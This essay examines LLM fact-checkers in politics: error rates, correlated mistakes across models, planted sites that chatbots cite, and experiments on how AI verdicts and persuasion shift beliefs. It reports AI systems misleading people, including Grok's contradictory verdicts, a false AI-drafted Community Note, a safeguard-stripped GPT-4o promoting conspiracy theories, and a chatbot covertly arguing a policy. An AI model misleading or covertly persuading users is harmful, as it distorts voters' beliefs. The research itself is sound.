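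If the governor who says that unemployment has halved means a fall from 6.1% to 3.3%, a good answer gives both figures and the size of the drop, 46%. For the Swiss claim, the answer can give foreigners' share of the unemployed as about 45% to 53%, depending on who does the counting, and add that about 95% of foreigners in the labour force have jobs. For the claim that migration is detrimental, it can report the estimated effects and state that the overall judgement depends on what the reader values. If the evidence is missing, it can state what nobody knows yet and give the date, so that someone who finds the answer a year later knows to look again.

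These answers take longer to read, and a checker can also give them to avoid a clear verdict. Grok may already be doing this, since many of the posts that got a mixed verdict in Wack and Warren's sample may have been true. When courts and recounts have settled whether an election was stolen, someone who asks should get a plain answer, not a survey of opinions.

Models rarely abstain outright, and the ones that DeVerna and colleagues tested were bad at judging when to do so. They typically answered "Not Enough Information" on fewer than 10% of claims. They often gave a verdict without the relevant fact-check, and sometimes abstained when they had it. They abstained almost twice as often on claims that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, its label for ridiculous falsehoods, probably because the software found the right article less often for those.

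Companies could improve their evaluations by testing how often their fact-checkers withhold a verdict as strictly as they test accuracy. A useful report would give the share of political claims on which the checker withheld a verdict, the error rate on the rest, and both numbers separately for each party's claims. Without the breakdown by party, a checker could look accurate and even-handed while withholding verdicts on one side's false claims.

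## What scale does to errors

How much harm a checker does depends on its error rate, which claims it judges, and whether its mistakes vary from user to user or are the same for everyone who asks.

### The same checker on different claims

Suppose a platform gives 100,000 political claims to a checker that correctly judges 90% of false claims and 90% of accurate ones. That is probably better than Grok did on the posts people questioned in early 2026.

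| Share of claims that are false | Falsehoods marked false | Accurate claims marked false | Precision | Share of "true" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 82,800 | 800 | 99% | 44% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% | Over 99% |

When a tenth of the claims are false, half of the claims the checker labels "false" are accurate. The checker makes 10,000 mistakes in every row, so its overall accuracy stays the same, but the share of false claims determines whether most of those mistakes are falsehoods it missed or accurate claims it labeled false.

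The first row is close to the mix in newsroom archives, if every verdict short of "true" counts as false. The second is close to the mix in what people ask Grok. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, suggests a similar share of accurate claims among users' questions. Five leading models judged 997 claims that Lenz's users had submitted, and at least three chose "True" for 502 of them. The last two rows are more like what a platform should expect if it ran the checker on ordinary posts that nobody had questioned.

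This checker marks 90% of false claims as false, but also 10% of accurate ones, so a "false" verdict multiplies the odds that a claim is false by nine. That verdict is right half the time when one in ten of the claims checked is false, and 90% of the time when half of them are.

Suppose the developer wants 90% precision where only a tenth of the claims are false. Catching every falsehood would raise precision from 50% to just 53%. To reach 90%, the developer would have to cut the share of accurate claims marked false from 10% to 1.1%, which would take a much better model. The platform could instead reach about 90% by running the same model only on claims that people have doubted, about half of which are false.

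Selecting which claims to check only helps if the selection adds information. If the same model picks out suspicious claims and then judges them, it will probably flag the same accurate claims both times. Questioned claims may also be harder than average, in which case the checker's accuracy would fall below 90%. Even so, how often a model's labels are right depends partly on which claims it judges, so a company that announces a better model without saying which claims those will be has left out important information.

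### One mistake, repeated

Suppose 100,000 voters want to know whether the governor's unemployment figure is correct. If each asks a different human checker, and each checker independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 voters get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that has the same 10% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100,000 get a wrong answer and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of wrong answers is 10,000 in both cases.

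In an election, one mistake repeated to everyone is still worse than scattered mistakes about many claims. Scattered mistakes will partly cancel out, since some hurt one party and some the other, but a repeated mistake pushes all voters in the same direction. It is also harder to notice, because voters don't see conflicting answers that would give them a reason to look again.

Real checkers fall between these extremes. Grok gave opposite answers about the fake Tel Aviv airport video within the same minute, so it misled some users and not others. Human mistakes aren't fully independent, because journalists quote the same experts and one newsroom's error reaches all its readers.

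### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same errors, so asking a second chatbot catches fewer of them than it would if models erred independently. The largest measurement of this overlap, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

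*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a still higher figure, 87%, for models that got the same legal question wrong. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Some of this overlap is due to the questions, since exam questions usually include one tempting wrong option that people also choose.

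In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, a task that resembles comparing a claim with its evidence in fact-checking. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters, compared with four to six for human annotators, so people also share errors, but considerably fewer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that agreement among nine independent judges would give.

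*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a bigger difference in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that connects these correlations to a checker's errors. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same claim is:

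p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Take two copies of the 90% checker, and let the platform mark a claim false only if both say so. With independent errors, both wrongly reject 1% of accurate claims. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the written answers of 15 open-weight models, the figure is 3.25%. Applied to 100,000 claims of which a tenth are false, the rule gives these results:

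| Checkers that must agree | Falsehoods marked false | Accurate claims marked false | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| Two, with independent errors | 8,100 | 900 | 90% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.25 | 8,325 | 2,925 | 74% |

A second model still helps a lot, but it leaves more than three times as many false alarms as it would if the two models' errors were independent. In a version of the test that read the models' judgements from their internal activity, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation but changed the share of false claims that both accepted by less than one percentage point. The models answered yes or no without reasoning or web search, and none of the datasets was about political news, so 0.25 is only a rough guide.

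*Beyond Benchmarks* provides evidence on the other side. Its five models had web access and could reason before answering, but they gave the same verdict on only 37% of the claims. On another 40% they differed by a single step, such as "True" against "Mostly True". At least two models were further apart on the remaining 23%, and the share was similar for political claims, at 25%. On 34 claims, one model chose "True" while another chose "False". The study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, and Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable judges.

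Models can disagree often, especially about partly true claims, and still tend to make the same mistake when two of them are wrong. Asking a second chatbot is worthwhile for readers because a conflicting answer is a good reason to look further, though agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

### The "No Kings" note

A mistake can also spread even after the safeguards have worked. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a clip on X of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle, one of the top contributors to Community Notes, drafted a note stating that the footage was from 2017. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X's system never approved the note, so only certain users could see the draft, but some of them took screenshots. Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post he later deleted, and people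 publicly accused MSNBC of manipulation. NewsGuard and the BBC both found that the video was from the October protest.

This was a false alarm about accurate footage. Nobody who saw the screenshot could tell from X whether raters had accepted the note. A senator's account then spread the screenshot to an audience the draft never reached.

The case suggests that the average error rate understates the risk. People who share screenshots look for drafts that embarrass their opponents, so a wrong note about a rival can travel much further than a hundred correct ones. AI writers give them more drafts to choose from. In the Columbia Journalism Review's analysis of notes written since September 2025, well over three-quarters of both human and AI notes had no rating yet.

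Still, a human volunteer could have made the same mistake about the video, and volunteers have written wrong notes before. Sofia Rubinson, a senior editor at NewsGuard, said it was the first time she could remember a note spreading a false claim by screenshot before raters had finished rating it. One case in several years of the programme is not evidence that this happens often.

### How one website can feed many answers

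A checker that searches the web can also repeat somebody else's mistake. Suppose a user asks about a candidate in a minor race that few newspapers have covered. The search returns a handful of pages, and a site written to match such questions ranks near the top. The model bases its answer on that site, and the next user who asks something similar probably gets an answer from the same page. The site's owner can therefore reach these users through the chatbot without attracting them to the site.

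*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses a Washington Post report published before the US midterms. One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, runs the Ballot Brief, a voter information site he built using AI. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Anthropic's Claude relied on established nonprofit voter guides in the first round of tests but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

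The tactic isn't limited to one party. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was drawing on sites of unknown origin. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026), ten of the sites each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race, and ChatGPT cited at least one of their articles in 19 responses, about half of those tested. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about McCann.

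Neither test shows that the chatbots repeated falsehoods. A site that prints only accurate statements about one candidate can still distort an answer about who cares most about prices. The chatbots were also asked for information rather than a verdict. A checker asked how McCann voted on a bill could find the official record, but one asked whether he has a detailed plan might find little besides the Beacon and his own campaign site.

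Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, according to Huo, so companies can filter out at least some of them. Chatbots also differ in the sources they use. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, but Claude almost never cited them.

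One planted site is therefore more likely to affect one company's chatbot than all of them, though the Ballot Brief reached three. There is less protection within a company. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that models from the same company cite similar sources, and that a small number of outlets receive a disproportionate share of citations. A site that becomes one of those outlets can affect everyone who uses the company's products.

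Foreign governments have tried the same thing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media, and argues that AI systems pose a greater threat through what they absorb and repeat than through what they create. The best recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), is more reassuring. Reporters and NewsGuard researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six leading chatbots with web access.

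On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it was right from the beginning, so some of the remaining quarter were muddled rather than wrong. For example, Meta AI treated a story that impersonators had attributed to the French magazine Le Point as genuine, and did not raise doubts until its sixth paragraph. The chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories.

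Chatbots most likely resist false claims from the Russian government better than those from a small site in Michigan because there is more competing coverage. Many reliable outlets reported on the shelling of the monastery, but few cover a House race in detail. Morgan Wack, who also co-wrote the study of Grok's missing confirmations, told NPR that his working paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard had already debunked all 15 stories in the test. Because every story was false, the test could not detect cases where chatbots wrongly flag true stories.

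This makes LLM fact-checking safer for national and international political claims. It is riskiest for claims about local candidates and ballot measures, because a few pages can make up most of what the model finds.

### How many people see the replies

Most of Grok's public mistakes reach few people, since the median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got 44 views. Four in five prompts were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers rarely look. If each of Grok's 312 answers about the fake airport video, right and wrong, had also got 44 views, they would have had about 13,700 in total, compared with 6.8 million for the video. Replies under such a popular post probably got more views than the median, but the video still misled more people than Grok's replies did.

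This finding weakens the argument that public bots are dangerous because everybody sees their errors. But a median doesn't show how many views the few viral replies get. If 1,000 replies get 44 views each and one gets a million, that one accounts for 96% of all the views, so the error rate on the most-viewed replies matters more than the overall rate. Bobek and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy, and nobody seems to have published an error rate weighted by views. X could calculate one, and it could have people check any verdict that passes, say, 10,000 views.

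The other limit is that public replies are only some of the answers AI gives. Werdmuller cites a Pew survey in which 42% of US adults said they use AI to ask questions. In private chats, thousands of people can get the same wrong answer without it appearing in any public thread.

### Is a machine's mistake easier to fix?

In one respect, an LLM's errors are clearly easier to correct than those of human checkers. A company can block a bad source or change a setting and affect every later answer, whereas thousands of human checkers who share a misconception have to unlearn it one by one. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Zesty Walnut Grackle eventually posted a correction with a screenshot of its wrong note.

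These fixes were narrow, though. Removing the summary for one question does not prevent errors on a reworded question or the next false story, and a correct Community Note did not stop Grok from calling the airport footage real in some later replies. Each company also has to fix its own product, so a mistake that several models share has to be fixed several times.

Someone has to find a mistake before it can be corrected, and the companies mostly learned of these mistakes from journalists. Volunteers had written a note on only 4.9% of the posts in Bobek and colleagues' data, so few of Grok's answers have a human correction beside them. A second model used as a checker will miss many of the errors it shares with the first.

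Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to find some of those errors without looking up the answers. They gave two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. In three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models jointly accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false. It can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is the usual pattern for a confident misconception.

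A company could run such a test every hour on the political claims users are asking about and have people review the contradictions. This would catch errors sooner than waiting for a reporter to call, but it would miss most of the shared errors.

Fixing the model doesn't help people who have already read the wrong answer. A newsroom can add a correction to its article, but it rarely knows who read the original. A chatbot's operator usually knows who received a wrong verdict, because it has a record of who asked. It could send a correction to every one of those accounts, including thousands of private users whom no journalist could reach. On X, it could also edit or reply to each of Grok's mistaken posts, though it couldn't correct screenshots of them. Sending these corrections would cost a company very little, and the ability to do so would be the strongest advantage of machine checking over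 human checking when a verdict is wrong.

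## What the verdicts do to readers

A verdict's effect on readers depends on whether they believe it as well as whether it is correct. Researchers usually measure this effect as discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 12 of 20 true headlines (60%) and 6 of 20 false ones (30%) has a discernment of 30 percentage points. A checker that made people doubt true and false headlines equally would not change their discernment, even if it correctly identified many of the false ones.

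### An early test with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because it used GPT-3.5. DeVerna and colleagues published it in December 2024 but ran most of it in March 2023. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. In each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline, and some could click to see it. In 2024, at reviewers' request, the researchers recruited more people and showed them fact-checks written by humans.

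ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but few of the true ones. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% by counting every unsure answer as wrong.

People who saw all of ChatGPT's fact-checks had 4.5 points less discernment than people who saw none, though a gap of that size could be chance. People who could click a button to see the fact-checks did about as well as those who saw none. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

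Most of ChatGPT's damage came from six headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines for which its verdict was uncertain rose by 9.12 points. Averaged over the 20 true and 20 false headlines, these two effects account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but six other headlines might have given a different result.

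The human fact-checks worked almost entirely by raising belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines hardly changed. Readers in this experiment mainly needed confirmation of accurate news, and ChatGPT gave it for three of 20 headlines. This fits the evidence from X, where people often question accurate posts.

The 18-point gap comes from comparing clear, correct human fact-checks with vague and often useless ones from ChatGPT, so it isn't a fair measure of human against machine. The human fact-checks were always right, opened with a plain statement such as "The above claim is True" and commented on the publisher's reputation. ChatGPT mostly hedged. The experiment therefore can't show how readers would respond to an LLM that was equally clear and accurate. In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna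 called the version of ChatGPT in the experiment "now outdated".

Among people given a button to see fact-checks, those who clicked it were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this, because belief didn't also jump among people who were shown every fact-check automatically. People who click on fact-checks are probably readier to believe headlines in the first place, or click to confirm what they already think. The result still matters for open public use, since it suggests that some people who ask for a verdict ignore it when it contradicts their view.

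### Bots that search the web

The left-leaning and right-leaning bots that He and colleagues tested were much closer to today's products, because they could search the web. The researchers limited each bot to news outlets from one side, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and instructed it to reflect that side's principles. In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned each bot about four of them and then rated the headlines again. In the second, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it for all eight. The bots began every answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

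| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A false alarm, where a bot called a true headline false, lowered trust in that headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. When a bot endorsed a false headline, trust changed less than half as much. Perhaps people more readily accept that a headline is wrong than that a dubious one is right. If this pattern holds more widely, false alarms do more harm per mistake than endorsements of false headlines, which makes the lack of published false-alarm rates more serious.

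The bots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the bot and the kind of headline, so participants' accuracy improved on average. The bots' task was fairly easy, though, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the researchers told the bots to cite such sites where possible. The study also had no control group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot, so some of the change may come from participants who wanted to show that they had listened.

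The bots' politics mattered surprisingly little. Conservatives moved towards the left-leaning bot's verdicts, and liberals towards the right-leaning bot's. In the first experiment, He and colleagues found one exception. When a true headline favoured the opposing side, participants' trust in it rose less if they saw the bot as belonging to that side too. This did not happen with false headlines.

This is encouraging for bots with a partisan tone but mostly correct verdicts, which He and colleagues tested, but less so if someone slants the verdicts, because participants also followed the bots' incorrect ones.

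Renault and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy but a different one about politics. In an experiment whose plan they registered in advance, 1,592 Americans saw LLM fact-checks, and their beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in earlier studies of professional fact-checks. That comparison is rough, because the earlier studies used other claims and other participants. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to it. Republicans were presumably more receptive, since they are also more likely to ask Grok for fact-checks. The two parties did not differ in this way when participants knew that a fact-check came from Perplexity.

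### Republicans and AI fact-checks

Republicans trust traditional fact-checkers less than Democrats do, so several researchers have tested whether Republicans respond better to AI fact-checking. Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed in which invented users endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. Some posts carried a label attributed to an AI system, to independent fact-checkers or to Community Notes. Across all label types, participants reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of the unlabelled misleading posts and 1.8 percentage points fewer of the labelled ones.

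The AI label reduced engagement with false posts in every version of her analysis. The effect of the Community Notes label disappeared in some versions, and independent fact-checkers' labels made no reliable difference. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. She also cites a 2020 study in which an AI label made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots. But 1.8 points is a small effect, and engagement includes angry reactions and critical comments, so lower engagement doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

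Before the 2024 presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, asked 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in 2020 to describe the claim they found convincing. Some then discussed that claim with an AI system that fact-checked it. They became less confident in the claim than people who had talked about something else and people who had only read a statement that it was wrong. The most convinced participants changed most. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked no better than giving them relevant information.

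An AI checker may therefore be more useful than a human one to people who distrust newsrooms, which is a point in favour of open public use. This advantage depends on the checker keeping a reputation for neutrality, which Grok may already have lost with part of the public.

### Why the experiments disagree

The obvious explanation for ChatGPT's failure in 2023 is that it was usually unhelpful about true headlines. It gave three correct, four wrong and 13 unsure verdicts on them. If each verdict had moved trust as much as the verdicts in He and colleagues' study did, average trust in true headlines would have changed by between −0.46 and +0.08 points on the five-point scale. This rough estimate would lead us to expect no benefit for true news, which is what happened, even though ChatGPT was good at spotting falsehoods.

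For false headlines, the same calculation predicts a drop in trust of about 0.8 points, but neither ChatGPT's correct verdicts nor the human fact-checks in the same experiment reduced belief much. The difference may come from how the studies measured these effects. DeVerna and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and compared different people, so they couldn't detect someone moving from mild to strong doubt. The study by He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after, which picks up smaller changes.

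The way a model expresses uncertainty probably matters too. ChatGPT often wrote that a claim was possible but that it had no information about whether it had happened. Some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning, and it lowered trust in false headlines in both of He and colleagues' experiments. But the studies differed in many other ways, and the rise in belief that DeVerna and colleagues found is based on two headlines.

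Warnings can also make readers doubt true news. In the first experiment by He and colleagues, the label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points, although in the second it raised trust slightly. When news is breaking and little evidence exists, withholding a verdict is often right, but it could still make people doubt an accurate early report. Companies could test this cheaply by showing people the same claim with differently worded warnings. "No reliable outlet has reported this yet, and the story is two hours old" might do less harm than a one-word label, because it gives readers a reason to wait.

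Labeling a text as AI-generated can make people think less of it without making it less persuasive. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of a representative sample of British adults, found that people rated an article as less accurate when its label attributed it to AI, but that the label had few other effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the finding in its title.

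A generic AI label also differs from the name of a product with a famous owner, which may be why reactions to Grok's name split by party and reactions to Perplexity's didn't. *Just the Facts* (2026), which pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories more among people who trusted AI. Trust in the particular source seems to matter more than whether the source is a machine.

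A verdict doesn't always affect belief and sharing in the same way. In the 2023 experiment, people became 11 points more willing to share a true headline when ChatGPT confirmed it, and nearly 10 points more willing to share a false one when ChatGPT was unsure about it. A platform that wants to reduce the spread of false posts could reasonably draw a different conclusion from this study than a voter who wants to know the truth.

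### When a persuasive answer is wrong

These experiments tested short verdicts and brief exchanges. Several teams have also tested how far a chatbot can mislead users who argue with it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. A model then argued for or against it.

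Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The standard GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants didn't seem to notice when a model was misleading them. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, and rated the model arguing for it as more collaborative.

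Accurate arguments had some advantages over false ones. Arguing against a theory changed beliefs by 40 points or more in 16% of participants, while arguing for one did so in 7%. Conversations that debunked a theory also made the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards much more accurate, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on the posts. What people say in public may therefore be harder to corrupt than the beliefs they report in a survey.

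Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points and left debunking about as effective as before. Belief still rose even though few of the model's claims were now plainly false, probably because true facts can mislead when presented selectively. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories.

A fact-checker that makes an unintentional mistake isn't trying to persuade anyone, so the 13.6 points are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. But a model that relies on a planted website or a misread statistic can still mislead readers, and it will defend the mistake with whatever supporting material it finds. If a chatbot wrongly tells a voter that the governor's unemployment figure is false and the voter objects, the chatbot may give five more reasons instead of checking again.

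The number of reasons a chatbot gives affects how persuasive it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models that tried to persuade them. Conversations changed opinions by 41% to 52% more than a single written message did. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A chatbot tuned to persuade people could therefore seem like a better fact-checker even as its accuracy fell.

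A friendly manner may add to the problem. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answer made them more sceptical. This is another reason for public bots to give links, although links only help people who open them.

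### How long the effect lasts

The effects of AI conversations on opinions fade but don't disappear immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the original change remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), whose later experiments used newer models, reports that 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. An AI system had also persuaded people to donate to Save the Children, but about four and a half months later the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate.

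The effects of correcting specific false claims may fade faster. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. Some received links, some a written explanation, and some a conversation in which a chatbot led them through the evidence before giving a verdict. The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, though the gain was very small, and all three formats made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, none of the formats worked better than no correction, and discernment had fallen the most among people who had used the chatbot.

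Human fact-checks have a mixed record too. Jaidka and colleagues cite one study in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom that could still detect the benefits after two weeks, and another in which the effects of correcting Covid misinformation in three countries wore off within weeks.

A wrong verdict published on the eve of an election would still have nearly its full effect when people vote, while one published two months earlier would probably have lost most of it. The effect of correct verdicts fades too, so a campaign that repeats a debunked claim can win back some of the people who had stopped believing it.

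Nobody seems to have measured how long a wrong verdict from an AI fact-checker affects what readers believe. This is hard to measure because researchers who mislead participants have to correct them, usually straight away. Costello and colleagues corrected theirs with a second conversation, which lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 19.2 points and left participants more sceptical of it than when they had started. That supports sending a correction to everyone who received a wrong verdict.

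But those participants had to read the correction within minutes, as part of the study. A notification that arrives three days later would reach fewer people. It would also have to overcome the continued influence effect, in which people often keep reasoning from a false claim after someone has explicitly retracted it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in its review of earlier research.

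### From experiments to ordinary use

Almost all of these experiments paid people to look at a claim and read the answer, but in ordinary use most people scroll past. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how large the difference between paid reading and ordinary use can be. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. Other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

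The eight weeks of quiet arguments changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the quiet arguments would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The quiet chatbot raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it do so. Participants still rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

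This is reassuring about covert influence, but it applies less well to fact-checking. Someone who asks whether a political claim is true has already raised the subject and wants an answer, as in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues report that election topics made up only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and all political and social issues about 5.75%. This rarity protects users of private chatbots much more than users of Grok, whose exchanges with it are often about politics. A short reply in a thread is weaker than a conversation, so the effect of one verdict on X probably lies between the two results.

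Long-term reliance is harder to assess. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real and discussed them with an AI system. Accuracy rose by 21% on average while people had the system's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start. Jaidka and colleagues also found that the chatbot group in India became less accurate on claims the chatbot had never discussed, which suggests that people hadn't learned its method of checking.

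The evidence for a loss of skill is still thin. Everyone in Rani and colleagues' study used the AI, so there was no control group to show whether accuracy would have fallen anyway, perhaps from boredom. The researchers had also removed the items the system misjudged, so participants couldn't learn when to distrust it. People who see Grok contradict itself may become more careful or stop trusting any fact-check. A one-month study of 67 people can't show which response is more common over several years.

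No experiment has measured the effect on public debate as a whole. Politicians might drop false claims if they expected instant checks, or they might learn to phrase them so that a bot rates them half true. People in an argument might accept a verdict and move on, or each side might quote the bot that supports its position. Such selective quoting is plausible because in the second experiment by He and colleagues, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Experiments that assign individuals to see a verdict or not can't detect these changes, since both groups are exposed to the same public debate. A platform could get better evidence by introducing a bot in some countries months before others and comparing what politicians say in the two sets of countries, although posts cross borders and elections differ.

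## Letting people decide what is published

Supporters of human control, the position between open public use and restriction, want the speed of a machine and a person to stop its mistakes. How well this works depends on who the people are and how much they have time to read. In a newsroom, a few trained editors approve each article, while on X, volunteers rate each note and a formula combines their ratings.

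### A newsroom that keeps the verdict

Full Fact's software ranks claims and spots repeated ones, and its 15 journalists do the rest of the work. When the software found MPs repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, Full Fact asked them to correct it, News Machines reports. During a five-hour presidential debate in Liberia, the software picked out claims for local journalists while the candidates were still speaking. More than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use the tools, which helped monitor 12 national elections through 2024.

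The software's mistakes rarely reach readers. If it wrongly matches two sentences, a journalist discards the match and loses a minute. If it ranks an important claim too low, nobody may check it. Full Fact doesn't seem to have published how often this happens. But a newsroom without the software would miss many more important claims, since no one can read 300,000 sentences a day.

This version is safe largely because it automates so little. Full Fact's articles are typically 1,000 words long, and a colleague reviews each one. The charity doesn't let software write them, because its journalists would then have to fact-check the draft as well. The tools therefore help journalists choose better claims more than they increase the number of checks. A newsroom that accepted LLM drafts could publish more, but its editors would have to catch the invented citations and the errors in fluent text that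 fact-checkers described to Bozkurt and colleagues.

### How bridging works

X can publish far more notes than a newsroom because it relies on volunteers. It scores each note by agreement between volunteer raters who usually disagree, a method called bridging. Under a simple majority vote, a party with more raters could push through its own notes and bury those of its opponents.

Each volunteer rates a note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The formula then predicts every rating from four parts:

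predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

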